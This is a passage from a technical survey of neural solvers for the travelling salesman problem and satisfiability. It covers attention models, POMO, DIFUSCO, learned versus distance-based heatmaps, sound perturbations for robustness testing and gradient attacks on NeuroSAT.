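On random instances with 100 cities, ConvTSP had a gap of 8.38% with greedy decoding. Farthest insertion, a simple rule that repeatedly adds a far-away city where it lengthens the tour least, did slightly better at 7.59%. Beam search with 1,280 partial tours reduced ConvTSP's gap to 2.11%, and choosing the shortest of the 1,280 finished tours instead of the highest-scoring one reduced it to 1.39%.

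ConvTSP's score for each road does not depend on which other roads decoding chooses. If an instance has two equally short tours, ConvTSP therefore tends to average them, as SAT networks do when they are trained on one arbitrary solution out of several.

### Choosing one city at a time

The attention model, which Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2018), in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!*, introduced, avoids this by choosing each city in light of the route so far. Its first part lets every city exchange messages with every other city for three rounds. Its second part builds the tour. At each step it combines the average state of all cities with the states of the first and the current city into a list of numbers $q$, the query, and compares this with a list $k_j$ for each city $j$:

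$$u_j = \begin{cases} 10\,\tanh\!\big(q^{\top}k_j/\sqrt{d}\big) & \text{if city } j \text{ is unvisited}\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad p_j = \frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_i e^{u_i}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the lists. Setting the value for visited cities to minus infinity is called *masking*. It makes their probability exactly zero, so the network can never return to a city too early. The probability of a whole tour $\pi$ for an instance $s$ is the product of the probabilities of its choices:

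$$p(\pi \mid s) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(\pi_t \mid s, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_{t-1})$$

For the tour A, B, E, C, D, the five factors might be 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1, and their product is 0.054. The last factor is always 1 because only one city is left. The network can adapt to an earlier choice but can't undo it. After A, B, C and D, it has to go to E, just as greedy decoding did.

Kool and colleagues trained this network by reinforcement learning, without any solved examples. The network samples a tour, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the expected length $L$. The gradient of this expected length is

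$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[(L(\pi) - b(s))\,\nabla \log p(\pi \mid s)\big]$$

The baseline $b(s)$ is a reference length for the instance. If the sampled tour is 50 km long and the baseline is 62 km, the factor in front is $-12$, and the update makes every choice in that tour more likely. If the lengths are swapped, the update makes those choices less likely. Without a baseline, every factor would be positive, and the network would learn slowly from noisy differences between them. For the baseline, Kool and colleagues use the length of the tour that the best version of the network so far produces by greedy decoding. They replace that version only when the new one is significantly better on 10,000 other instances.

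In reinforcement learning, the only feedback is the length of the tour, which takes $n$ additions to compute. Ba and colleagues point out that a network trained to imitate a solver is unlikely to surpass it, a limit that reinforcement learning doesn't have. This hardly matters on 100 cities, where Concorde's tours are already optimal, but it matters more on large instances, where good labels take a lot of computation. The attention model's optimality gap on 100 cities was 4.53% with greedy decoding and 2.26% with the best of 1,280 sampled tours.

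*POMO* (Kwon, Choo and colleagues, 2020) keeps this network and changes the training. The tour A–B–E–C–D–A is the same whichever city comes first, but the attention model learns to prefer particular starting cities. POMO makes the network produce $N$ tours from $N$ different starting cities and uses their average length as the shared baseline. If five tours measure 50, 50, 50, 56 and 62 km, the baseline is 53.6 km. Training then makes the choices in the first three tours more likely and those in the other two less likely. With the older baseline, most sampled tours are longer than the greedy one, so most of the feedback is negative. *Cluster-Aware Attention-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pickup and Delivery Problems* (2026) still uses POMO's baseline, for vehicles that collect and deliver goods.

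POMO uses the same idea when solving new instances, running greedy decoding from every starting city and keeping the shortest tour. In the five-city example, greedy decoding from E instead of A finds the 50 km tour, even with the wrong score for B–C. POMO also flips and rotates the map to make eight versions of each instance. The shortest tour is the same in all of them, but the network often produces different tours. With all eight versions, Kwon and colleagues reached a gap of 0.14% on 100 cities. Full training for this size took about a week on a single graphics processor, though most of the improvement came on the first day.

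### Refining a noisy set of roads

*DIFUSCO* (Sun and Yang, 2023) applies a diffusion model to the travelling salesman problem. It represents a tour as a table with a 1 for each road in the tour and a 0 for every other road. During training, the program takes a known good tour and flips each entry with a small probability in each of up to 1,000 steps. By the last step, the table is indistinguishable from coin flips. The network receives the cities and a partly scrambled table, and learns to predict the original tour. Like ConvTSP, the network keeps states for both cities and roads.

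To solve a new instance, the program starts from a random table. Like the diffusion model for SAT, it alternates between predicting a solution and adding back some noise. It does this for 50 steps, adding less noise each time. Different random starts can lead to different tables, so when two tours are equally short, a run can settle on one of them instead of averaging the two.

Sun and Yang note that nothing ensures the final table is a valid tour, so they keep the probabilities from the last step as a heatmap and build a tour from it by inserting roads. They divide each road's score by its length, consider the roads from highest result to lowest, and reject any road that would give a city a third road or close a loop before it includes every city. With the five-city scores, this accepts A–B, C–D, A–D and B–E. It rejects B–C because B already has two roads, and C–E completes the 50 km tour.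 B–E came before B–C because the scores were divided by length (0.60/9 against 0.70/12).

On larger instances, the last insertions have to join the remaining pieces even if they are far apart. Sun and Yang therefore add *2-opt*, a local search that is like the one in LKH-3 but exchanges only two roads at a time. Starting from the 62 km tour, 2-opt can replace A–B and D–E with A–D and B–E, which gives 56 km. Replacing B–C and A–E with A–B and C–E then gives 50 km. They also tested a tree search that uses the heatmap to choose larger exchanges. The table shows DIFUSCO's gaps in percent. For 10,000 cities, the gaps are measured against tours by LKH-3 because Concorde could not solve those instances.

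| Decoding | 500 cities | 1,000 cities | 10,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road insertion only | 10.85 | 13.06 | 36.75 |
| Road insertion, then 2-opt | 1.49 | 1.90 | 3.10 |
| Best of 16 heatmaps, each with 2-opt | 0.57 | 1.43 | 2.95 |
| Tree search | 0.46 | 1.17 | 2.58 |

On these instances, 2-opt removes between 85% and 92% of the excess length, but the network still gives it a good starting point. On 100 cities, 2-opt left a gap of 3.54% without a network and 0.24% when it started from DIFUSCO's tour. *Blackout DIFUSCO* (2025), a later variant, describes this kind of refinement as following the first tour whether that tour comes from one heatmap or several.

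Later diffusion solvers build search into the network's prediction loop. *Leveraging Structural Constraints for Diffusion-based Neural TSP Solvers* (Basson and Preux, 2026) traces this development through three solvers. T2TCO adds a search at solving time that uses gradients to steer the heatmap towards shorter tours. FT2T replaces the many denoising steps with a *consistency model*, which learns to go directly from any noise level to a finished prediction. At every step, IDEQ turns the intermediate prediction into a valid tour that 2-opt can't improve. It also trains the network to reach any tour that local search would turn into the same result, instead of one exact target.

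Basson and Preux combine these ideas in a method called PCI. It takes FT2T's trained network unchanged, decodes its prediction by road insertion, applies 2-opt, adds noise and predicts again. With 2-opt in place of FT2T's gradient search, PCI had an average gap of 0.17% on 500 cities and 0.31% on 1,000, compared with 0.22% and 0.36% for FT2T, and took up to 30–40% less time.

### What the networks guarantee

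Masking and the rejection rule in road insertion guarantee a valid tour whatever the scores, even from an untrained network, but they don't limit the tour's length. 2-opt never lengthens a tour, and when it stops, no exchange of two roads can shorten the tour, but it can still be much longer than the shortest one. Training only reduces the average length on instances like those used in training. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2024) report in *Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems* that POMO does much worse on instances altered to mislead it.

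Some classical methods guarantee a bound on the length of the tour. *Purity Law for Generalizable Neural TSP Solvers* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the Christofides algorithm never produces a tour more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest. A program could run this algorithm alongside a network and keep the shorter tour, which would then also be within the bound. But the guarantee would come entirely from Christofides, and networks usually produce tours much less than 50% longer than the shortest.

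Another kind of network answers only the decision version of the problem, whether a tour within a given length exists. Prates, Avelar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Solve NP-Complete Problems*, trained one on pairs of examples made from solved instances. The examples in a pair have the same cities, but one has a target length slightly below the optimum and the other slightly above it. For the five-city instance, the targets might be 49 and 51 km, with the answers "no" and "yes". As with NeuroSAT's pairs of formulas, the network can't rely on superficial differences, because the two examples differ only in the target. The survey *Learning Combinatorial Optimization on Graphs* (2020) describes how roads in the network carry their lengths and exchange messages with the cities they connect.

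This network gives weaker evidence than the tour-building ones. A "yes" comes without a tour, so nobody can check it by adding up the road lengths. A correct "no" would be a lower bound on the length of the shortest tour, but the network's answer comes without a proof.

### Do learned scores beat simple distances?

If search does so much of the work, a cheap heatmap might do as well as a learned one. The debate about this centres on the tree search that many heatmap solvers share. It starts from a tour drawn with the help of the scores and tries exchanges of two or more roads. It prefers to add roads with a high potential

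$$z_{ij} = w_{ij}/\bar w_i + \alpha\,\Big(\ln(1+m)\,/\,(1+c_{ij})\Big)^{1/2}$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ starts at 100 times the heatmap score, and $\bar w_i$ is the average weight of city $i$'s roads. The number of choices so far is $m$, and $c_{ij}$ is the number of times the search has chosen this road. The first term favours roads with good scores, the second favours roads that the search has rarely tried, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. When an exchange shortens the tour, the weights of the new roads go up, so the search gradually corrects the initial scores.

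Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared learned heatmaps with SoftDist, a formula that uses only the distances $d_{ij}$:

$$\Phi_{ij} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-d_{ik}/\tau}}$$

SoftDist has one parameter, $\tau$, which controls how strongly it favours short roads. Xia and colleagues chose $\tau$ by running the full search on training instances and keeping the value that gave the shortest tours. The models that produce learned heatmaps aren't trained on the search's results, because running the search during training is slow and provides no gradient. With the default search settings, SoftDist beat three of the four learned heatmaps at every size tested. DIFUSCO's was better, with a gap of 1.18% on 1,000 cities compared with 2.20% for SoftDist, but computing its heatmaps took 3.6 times as long as the search.

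Xia and colleagues then switched to search settings from UTSP, a network trained without solved examples. On 1,000 cities, the learned heatmaps now gave gaps of 1.56% to 2.11%, and a heatmap with the same value for every road gave 1.85%. They concluded that learned heatmaps add little, and they found that the whole approach performed far worse than LKH-3 given the same computing time.

In *Comment on paper*, Min (2024), one of UTSP's developers, objected that Xia and colleagues had not run every step on the same hardware, had counted the time for reading and writing files only for UTSP, and had tuned only SoftDist. With consistent timing on 1,000 cities, UTSP's gap was 1.65% and SoftDist's was 1.73%, in nearly the same time. The timing correction is reasonable, but it leaves a difference of 0.08 percentage points, and on 500 cities in the same experiment SoftDist had the smaller gap, 1.03%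 compared with 1.09% for UTSP.

The objection about tuning is more serious, and *Beyond the Heatmap* (2024) addresses it by tuning the search separately for every heatmap. The settings had a large effect. With DIMES, a network trained by reinforcement learning, the gap on 10,000 cities ranged from 4.86% to 91.31% depending on the settings. The study also introduced an even simpler heatmap, which scores a road by whether it leads to a city's nearest neighbour, its second nearest and so on. The scores are the frequencies of these ranks in optimal or near-optimal tours. These are the gaps after tuning, in percent:

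| Heatmap | 500 cities | 1,000 cities | 10,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 1.16 | 3.79 |
| Neighbour rank | 0.50 | 0.85 | 2.13 |
| SoftDist | 0.43 | 0.80 | 2.94 |
| UTSP | 0.90 | 1.53 | not tested |
| DIFUSCO | 0.33 | 0.53 | 2.36 |

UTSP's heatmap did worse than no heatmap, which weakens Min's defence of it. DIFUSCO's heatmap was the best on 500 and 1,000 cities, but neighbour rank beat it on 10,000. The comparison also favours DIFUSCO, because every method had the same search time, without counting the time spent making heatmaps. On 1,000 cities, DIFUSCO took almost 12 minutes to make its heatmaps and just over 3 minutes to search. The simple methods could have used those 12 minutes to search longer.

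Simple heatmaps do well because short tours have a regular local structure. According to *Beyond the Heatmap*, more than 94% of the steps in the best tours go to one of a city's five nearest neighbours, and more than 99% go to one of the ten nearest. Liu and colleagues found that for about 92% of the roads in near-optimal tours, a circle with the road as its diameter contains no other city. A network still has the harder task of choosing among a few nearby cities, and DIFUSCO's lead on problems with 500 and 1,000 cities suggests that it has partly learned to do so.

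## What counts as a small change when the correct answer can change too?

Robustness tests for neural networks come from image recognition. A researcher alters the pixels of a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice, then checks whether the network still recognises the object. The test is fair because the change doesn't affect the correct label. Zhou and colleagues point out that this criterion doesn't carry over to routing problems, where changing a small part of an instance can change the best solution completely.

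Suppose four cities lie at the corners of a square with 1 km sides and a fifth lies near its centre. The shortest tour goes around the square and visits the fifth city between two neighbouring corners. These are the southern corners if the city lies one metre south of the centre, and the northern corners if it lies one metre north. Moving the city two metres from one position to the other therefore replaces three of the tour's five roads. The shortest length changes by at most 4 m, because every tour reaches the city by two roads and each road's length changes by at most 2 m. In satisfiability, a small change can flip the answer itself, as in NeuroSAT's training pairs, where a satisfiable and an unsatisfiable formula differ by a single literal.

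A correct solver must therefore react to some small changes and ignore others, and a tester has to know which are which. Solving every changed instance with an exact solver would settle this, but it takes too long for large instances. The old answer often doesn't help much either. Archetti, Bertazzi and Speranza (2003), in *Reoptimizing the traveling salesman problem*, proved that finding the shortest tour after adding or removing one city is NP-hard, even when the old shortest tour is known. Three cities have only one tour, so anyone with a fast method for adding a city could start there and find the shortest tour of any instance by adding the other cities one at a time. According to *Reoptimization of Parameterized Problems* (2018), updating the answer after a small change is also NP-hard for many other NP-hard problems.

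### Formulas with a known answer

Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, avoid this difficulty by testing networks only with changes after which they still know the correct answer. They call these changes *sound*. If $I$ is the unchanged or *clean* instance, $Y$ its answer and $f$ the network, the test looks for the allowed change that hurts the network most:

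$$\max_{\tilde I \in G(I,Y)} \ell\big(f(\tilde I), \tilde Y\big)$$

Here $G(I,Y)$ is the set of changed instances that are allowed, $\tilde Y$ is the updated answer and $\ell$ measures the error. The worst instance the search finds is called an *adversarial instance*.

There are three rules for formulas. The small formula that introduced the literal-clause graph shows how they work:

$$(x_1 \vee x_2 \vee \neg x_3)\wedge(x_1 \vee x_3)$$

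Setting $x_1$ true, $x_2$ false and $x_3$ true satisfies the formula and makes the literals $x_1$, $\neg x_2$ and $x_3$ true. For satisfiable formulas, a tester may add and remove literals as long as every clause keeps at least one literal that is true under the known assignment. In the first clause only $x_1$ is true, so it has to stay unless the tester adds $\neg x_2$ or $x_3$. The tester may drop $x_2$ and $\neg x_3$ from this clause, and either literal from the second. The result could be $(x_1)\wedge(x_3)$, for example, which the original assignment still satisfies.

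For unsatisfiable formulas, a tester may remove any literals as long as no clause becomes empty, because removing a literal only makes a clause harder to satisfy. This rule would be wrong for satisfiable formulas. Removing three literals from the example can leave $(\neg x_3)\wedge(x_3)$, which is unsatisfiable.

The last rule also applies to unsatisfiable formulas. A tester may add, remove or change clauses freely as long as some subset of the clauses remains unsatisfiable on its own. Adding the clauses $(x_3)$ and $(\neg x_3)$ to the example makes it unsatisfiable, whatever happens to the two original clauses. For a formula from a dataset, the tester usually doesn't know a small contradictory subset. Geisler and colleagues therefore keep all the original clauses in their tests and only add new ones.

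These rules are stricter than they need to be. Removing $x_1$ from the first clause of the example breaks the rule for satisfiable formulas, because the known assignment no longer satisfies the formula, but setting $x_1$ and $x_2$ both to true still does. A tester who follows the rules misses some valid changes but never assigns a wrong label.

A formula remains a valid problem however much it changes, whereas an image that changes too much becomes meaningless. The limit on the number of changes therefore serves a different purpose for formulas than for images. Geisler and colleagues interpret it as the size of a possible distribution shift, a difference between the training instances and those the network has to solve later.

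Some changes to a formula never alter whether it is satisfiable, so a tester can use them without knowing the answer. *Augment with Care* (Duan, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2022) takes several from the preprocessing steps of SAT solvers. One adds a clause that follows from two others by resolution. In the example, the two clauses contain $x_3$ with opposite signs and together imply $(x_1 \vee x_2)$, so adding this clause does not affect satisfiability. The tester can then delete $(x_1 \vee x_2 \vee \neg x_3)$, because any assignment that satisfies the shorter clause also satisfies the longer one. Another change, variable elimination, replaces all clauses containing a variable with the clauses that resolution derives from them. Eliminating $x_3$ from the original formula leaves only $(x_1 \vee x_2)$.

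Duan and colleagues found that training a network on altered formulas worked much better when the changes preserved satisfiability. Without using labels, they trained the network to produce similar internal states for two altered versions of the same formula, then fitted a simple classifier to these states using 100 labelled formulas. The formulas had 10 or 20 variables. The best combinations of changes that preserve satisfiability gave accuracies of 86% to 97%, depending on the type of formula, while the best combinations of generic graph changes, such as deleting random clauses, gave 54% to 70%. On formulas of NeuroSAT's type, adding clauses derived by resolution gave 86.4%, while adding the same number of random clauses gave 55.6%.

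### Adding a city to a solved map

For the travelling salesman problem, Geisler and colleagues add cities. Visiting a new city $Z$ on the way from $A$ to $B$ adds a detour of

$$\delta_Z(A,B) = d(A,Z) + d(Z,B) - d(A,B)$$

where $d$ is the distance between two cities. Suppose that $P$ and $Q$ are neighbours on the shortest tour, and that the detour between them is shorter than the detour between any other pair of cities. Then inserting $Z$ between $P$ and $Q$ gives the shortest tour of the enlarged instance. The comparison has to include pairs that aren't neighbours on the old tour, because the new tour could visit the cities in a different order.

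To prove this, take any tour $T$ of all the cities, and let $R$ and $S$ be the neighbours of $Z$ on it. Removing $Z$ and joining $R$ directly to $S$ leaves a tour of the old cities, which can't be shorter than the old optimum $L^*$. Putting $Z$ back adds the detour between $R$ and $S$, so

$$L(T) \;\ge\; L^* + \delta_Z(R,S) \;\ge\; L^* + \delta_Z(P,Q)$$

The right-hand side is the length of the old tour with $Z$ inserted between $P$ and $Q$, so no tour is shorter. The proof uses no geometry, so it holds for any table of distances that are the same in both directions.

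If a new city is added at $(0.5, -0.1)$, 100 m south of the square with 1 km sides and its southwest corner at $(0, 0)$, the shortest detour to it is between the two southern corners, at $2\sqrt{0.26} - 1 \approx 0.0198$ km. The next shortest is 0.304 km, between diagonally opposite corners. The new shortest tour is therefore 4.0198 km long, and no solver is needed to find it. The rule also confirms the 50 km tour in the five-city example used above to explain decoding. Cities A to D form a rectangle with a 38 km tour, the detour to E between B and C is $9 + 15 - 12 = 12$ km, and every other detour is more than 15 km.

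The rule has to reject instances in which a new city changes the order of the old ones. Suppose the square contains a city M at $(0.5, 0.45)$, slightly south of the centre. The shortest tour visits M between the southern corners and is 4.345 km long. A new city Z is then added at $(0.5, 0.55)$. Inserting Z at the best place on the old tour gives 4.516 km, but a tour that visits M and Z one after the other between the two western corners is only 4.445 km long. The rule rejects this instance because the detour through Z between M and the northwestern corner adds 0.029 km, less than any detour through Z on the old tour.

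The test also rejects some instances where insertion would have been correct. A city at the exact centre of the empty square lies on the straight line between opposite corners, so the detour between them is zero and the test fails. For maps in the plane, Geisler and colleagues allow the comparison to skip pairs on the outer boundary that aren't next to each other on it, because a shortest tour never crosses itself. The test still fails, because the detours for all four sides tie at 0.414 km and the rule requires a single shortest detour. The proof only needs no other detour to be shorter, so ties don't invalidate it, and inserting the city on any side gives a shortest tour of 4.414 km.

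A tester can add several cities one at a time, repeating the check with the earlier additions included. If the check fails, the tester can still insert the new city where it lengthens the tour least. Archetti and colleagues proved that the resulting tour is at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one, compared with a factor of 2 when the same insertion method builds the whole tour from scratch.

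### Changes that can only help

The city-insertion rule needs the shortest tour of the clean instance, which is unknown for many large instances. *A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2022) avoids this requirement by using *no-worse-optimum* perturbations, which are changes that can't make the best achievable cost worse. One such change is lowering a cost. Halving the distance between two cities, for example, leaves every tour the same length or shorter, so the shortest tour can't get longer. Another is dropping a constraint. In scheduling, removing the requirement that one job wait for another leaves every old schedule valid and may allow a faster one.

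If a solver's answer gets worse after such a change, the solver is at fault. Let $c(f(I))$ be the cost of the solver's answer and $c^*(I)$ the best possible cost. Then

$$c^*(\tilde I) \le c^*(I)\ \text{ and }\ c(f(\tilde I)) > c(f(I)) \;\Rightarrow\; c(f(\tilde I)) - c^*(\tilde I) > c(f(I)) - c^*(I)$$

The solver's cost has gone up while the optimum has not, so the excess over the optimum has grown by at least as much as the cost has. The optimality gap in percent has grown too.

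The 3 km by 4 km rectangle from the first section shows what the test can miss. Its tours are 14, 16 and 18 km long. Halving one of the two 5 km diagonals shortens the 16 km tour to 13.5 km, which is now the shortest, and the 18 km tour to 15.5 km. If a solver returned the 14 km tour before the change and now returns the 15.5 km tour, it fails the test, with a gap of 14.8%. If it keeps returning the 14 km tour, it passes, although that tour was optimal and is now 3.7% too long. Failing the test proves that the solver has a fault, since an exact solver that runs to the end always passes, but passing doesn't prove that the answer is good.

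Halving one distance usually produces a table of distances that no set of points on a map could have. Lu and colleagues apply the change to the asymmetric travelling salesman problem, where each instance is already a table and the distance from A to B can differ from the distance from B to A. Networks that read coordinates, such as the attention model, can't take such a table as input.

### Changes that should make no difference

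Some changes don't affect which answers are correct. Renaming a formula's variables or reordering its clauses affects neither its satisfiability nor its set of solutions, apart from the names. Rotating, reflecting or moving a map keeps all distances the same, and rescaling it multiplies the length of every tour by the same factor, so the shortest tours stay the same. These *symmetries* are useful for testing a solver, because if its answer gets better or worse after such a change, it has used information irrelevant to the problem.

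A GNN ignores some of these changes by construction, because its nodes have no names or order. Other changes alter the numbers that the network receives:

| Change | Does a typical GNN ignore it by construction? |
|---|---|
| Renaming variables, reordering clauses | Yes |
| Swapping a variable with its negation everywhere | Yes, in NeuroSAT's graph, where both literals start with the same state |
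| Renumbering the cities | Yes for the scores, but greedy decoding may start at a different city |
| Moving, rotating or reflecting the map | Only if the network uses distances and no coordinates |
| Rescaling the map | Only if the program first rescales every map to a standard size |
| Adding a clause derived by resolution | No |

Conventional programs can depend even on the order of their input. *Distribution-Aware Programming* (2026) describes a method that learns specialised solver programs from experience, and tests these programs by randomly renumbering the vertices of each test graph in nine sets of instances. All the programs still found valid solutions as often as before. The average solution quality hardly changed on seven sets but did change on the other two, which means that the programs for those two sets were exploiting the numbering.

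For maps, one remedy is to build the symmetry into the network. *Symmetry-preserving graph attention network to solve routing problems at multiple resolutions* (2023) does this with an architecture designed to give the same result when the map is rotated, moved or rescaled. *Sym-NCO* (Kim, Park and Park, 2022) instead keeps the existing architecture and changes the training. It extends POMO, which compares each tour with the average of several tours of the same map. In Sym-NCO, the network solves $L$ rotated copies of each map $K$ times each, and training compares each tour with the average of all $L \times K$ tours. If the network finds a 50 km tour of a map but a 62 km tour of its rotated copy, the average is 56 km, so training favours the choices in the 50 km tour. Comparing each tour only with others from the same copy would give the network no signal that it does worse at one angle than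 at another.

A second term in the training loss encourages similar internal states for a map and its rotated copy. Both measures reduce but don't eliminate the network's dependence on the map's angle, so a tester should still try rotated maps. Solving eight flipped and rotated versions of each map, as POMO does, helps only because some dependence remains.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

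In image recognition, training a network to withstand small changes often makes it less accurate on unchanged images. One reason is that the training may teach wrong answers, because it keeps the old label even when a change has moved the image into another category. A similar rule for formulas would be that flipping one literal must never change the answer. The two formulas in each NeuroSAT pair differ by one flipped literal, and only one of them is satisfiable. A solver that followed this rule would give both the same answer and be right exactly half the time, while a perfect solver would break the rule on every pair.

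With sound changes, the test only ever demands the correct answer. Geisler and colleagues conclude that no trade-off has to exist in principle. Define the ordinary risk of a solver $f$ and its adversarial risk as its average errors on clean instances and on the worst allowed changes:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(I),Y)\big], \qquad R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\tilde I \in G(I,Y)} \ell\big(f(\tilde I),\tilde Y\big)\Big]$$

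The adversary may leave the instance unchanged, so $R(f) \le R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f)$ for every solver $f$. A solver that is always correct has $R = R_{\mathrm{adv}} = 0$, so the lowest possible adversarial risk is zero, and any solver that reaches it also has zero ordinary risk.

This requires an error measure that treats all optimal answers alike, such as the optimality gap, which is zero for every shortest tour. ConvTSP's training loss counts only the tour that Concorde returned as correct, even if others are equally short.

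The argument also depends on what Geisler and colleagues call a "sufficiently expressive" network, one that can represent the always-correct solver. Exact solvers exist, but unless P = NP, a network with a fixed number of rounds gets some instances wrong. Its lowest achievable risk may then be above zero, and the proof no longer applies. Suppose one version of a network errs on 5% of clean instances and 60% of adversarial ones, and another errs on 10% and 30%. If the network can't reduce both error rates at once, choosing between the versions involves a real trade-off, even though a perfect solver would beat both. Zhou and colleagues observe such a trade-off in routing networks and attribute it to insufficient capacity.

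### How stable can a solver's output be?

The tests so far judge whether the new answer is good. A separate body of theory asks how much the answer itself changes. Varma and Yoshida (2019), in *Average Sensitivity of Graph Algorithms*, define the *average sensitivity* of an algorithm $A$ on a graph $G$ with edges $E$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_{e \sim E}\Big[d_{\mathrm{Ham}}\big(A(G),\, A(G-e)\big)\Big]$$

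Here $G-e$ is the graph without the randomly chosen edge $e$, and the Hamming distance $d_{\mathrm{Ham}}$ counts the positions where the two outputs differ. For a randomised algorithm, Varma and Yoshida compare the probability distributions of the outputs. *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) treats this work as the theoretical side of robustness research, next to the sound and no-worse-optimum rules. But low sensitivity doesn't imply good answers, since, as Varma and Yoshida note, an algorithm that always returns the same output has a sensitivity of zero and is useless. The important question is how stable an algorithm can be at a given solution quality.

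Exact algorithms for the same problem can differ widely in average sensitivity, which is how much the output changes on average when a random edge is removed from the graph. Kruskal's and Prim's algorithms both find the cheapest set of edges that connects a graph. Removing an edge changes at most about one edge of Kruskal's output on average, but the change in Prim's can be proportional to the number of edges in the graph. For other problems, every exact algorithm is unstable. For example, any exact algorithm for finding the largest set of edges that share no endpoints may have to change a number of edges proportional to the number of nodes $n$. Accepting a set half as large reduces the average sensitivity to at most 1.

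Average sensitivity concerns the removal of a random edge. *Lipschitz Continuous Algorithms for Covering Problems* (2023) contrasts it with *Lipschitz continuity*, which limits the change in the output after any change to the weights, however small. *Courcelle's Theorem for Lipschitz Continuity* (2025) lists shortest paths, spanning trees and vertex covers among the problems with Lipschitz continuous algorithms, though most of these algorithms give approximate solutions. No exact solver for the travelling salesman problem can be Lipschitz continuous, because moving a city across the centre of the square by even a millimetre replaces three of the five roads in the tour.

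For satisfiability, a small change to the formula can force a large change in the solution, even when the formula can be solved in polynomial time. Colouring the nodes of a path with two colours so that neighbours differ is a SAT problem with two clauses per edge, $(x_u \vee x_v)\wedge(\neg x_u \vee \neg x_v)$. Varma and Yoshida proved that every algorithm for this problem has an average sensitivity proportional to $n$, the number of nodes. Suppose a path is cut into two pieces, one of which has an even number of nodes. The two ends of the even piece must have different colours, so whatever colours an algorithm gives the pieces, they clash when one end of the even piece is joined to a given end of the other piece and fit when the other end is joined there instead. When they clash, the algorithm has to recolour every node in one of the pieces.

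Accepting imperfect assignments doesn't fully remove the problem. *Sensitivity Lower Bounds for Approximation Algorithms* (Fleming and Yoshida, 2024) proves that, for some constants $\varepsilon, \delta > 0$, any algorithm that satisfies at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the clauses in every satisfiable 3-SAT formula must, on some formulas, change on the order of $n^{\delta}$ variables when a single clause is removed. This holds even for algorithms with unlimited computing time.

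This result implies a minimum number of rounds for GNNs. In a fixed number of rounds, messages travel only a fixed distance. If each variable occurs in a limited number of clauses, as in the formulas that Fleming and Yoshida use, removing one clause can affect only a limited number of variables, however large the formula is. A network that runs a fixed number of rounds and sets each variable from that variable's own state is therefore too stable to come close to satisfying all large satisfiable formulas, however it is trained. The number of rounds has to grow at least in proportion to $\log n$. Skenderi and colleagues recommend $2n$ rounds for random 3-SAT, which is far above this minimum.

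## How badly do small, chosen changes mislead the networks?

The rules for sound changes allow far too many edits to try one at a time. A formula of NeuroSAT's type with 40 variables has 80 literals and more than 200 clauses, so there are over 16,000 places to add or remove a literal and over 120 million pairs of such edits. Most of them do little harm, so Geisler and colleagues use the gradient, which is also used in training, to find the harmful ones. Training calculates how the error changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. An attack instead keeps the weights fixed, calculates how the error changes with each part of the instance, and adjusts the instance to increase the error.

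### How the search works

A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but a literal is either in a clause or not. The attack therefore starts by *relaxing* the formula, which means that a literal can belong to a clause partially. Let $A$ be a table with a row for every literal and a column for every clause, with a 1 where the clause contains the literal and a 0 elsewhere. A second table $M$ of the same size holds a weight between 0 and 1 for each possible edit. The network receives the combined table

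$$\tilde A = A + (1-2A)\odot M$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the tables entry by entry. This turns a 0 in $A$ into the weight of the edit and a 1 into 1 minus the weight. If removing a literal has a weight of 0.3, for example, 70% of the literal's message still gets through.

The program then repeats one update. It changes $M$ in the direction that increases the network's error $\ell$ and applies a projection $\Pi$, which brings $M$ back to what the rules allow:

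$$M \leftarrow \Pi\big[M + \alpha\,\nabla_{M}\,\ell(f(\tilde A), y)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the network, $y$ is the correct answer and $\alpha$ is the step size. Take the formula $(x_1 \vee x_2 \vee \neg x_3)\wedge(x_1 \vee x_3)$ again, with $x_1$ true, $x_2$ false and $x_3$ true as the known assignment and a budget of one edit. After the first step, $M$ might contain 0.9 for adding $\neg x_2$ to the second clause, 0.5 for removing $x_2$ from the first and 0.2 for removing $x_3$ from the second. These weights add up to 1.6, which is over the budget, so the projection subtracts 0.2 from each to give 0.7, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 1. It also sets the weight of every forbidden edit to 0, such as removing $x_1$ from the first clause, where it is the only true literal.

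At the end, the program turns the weights into real edits by treating each weight as a probability and drawing edits at random, so it would add $\neg x_2$ with a probability of 70%. Geisler and colleagues take 500 steps, draw 19 sets of edits, add a 20th set containing the edits with the largest weights, and keep the set that causes the largest error. The attacker needs to know the network's weights. Each step takes about as much computation as one training step on the same formula.

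### NeuroSAT under attack

Geisler and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on 50,000 formulas with 10 to 40 variables. This is far fewer than the millions in the original experiment, but the network still classified 89% of new formulas correctly. They let the attack change 5% of literal occurrences, about 50 edits in a formula with 40 variables.

Before the attack, NeuroSAT recognised 79% of the satisfiable formulas. A single gradient step reduced this to 26%, and the full attack reduced it to less than 20%. The same number of random edits only reduced it to 74%. Even with a budget of 0.2%, or two edits in a formula with 40 variables, the attack reduced it to below 50%. With the 5% budget, Geisler and colleagues had to draw an average of 9,532 random sets of edits to do as much damage as the attack. With a 1% budget, the average was 1,257. These averages would have been higher if they had not stopped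 counting at 20,000.

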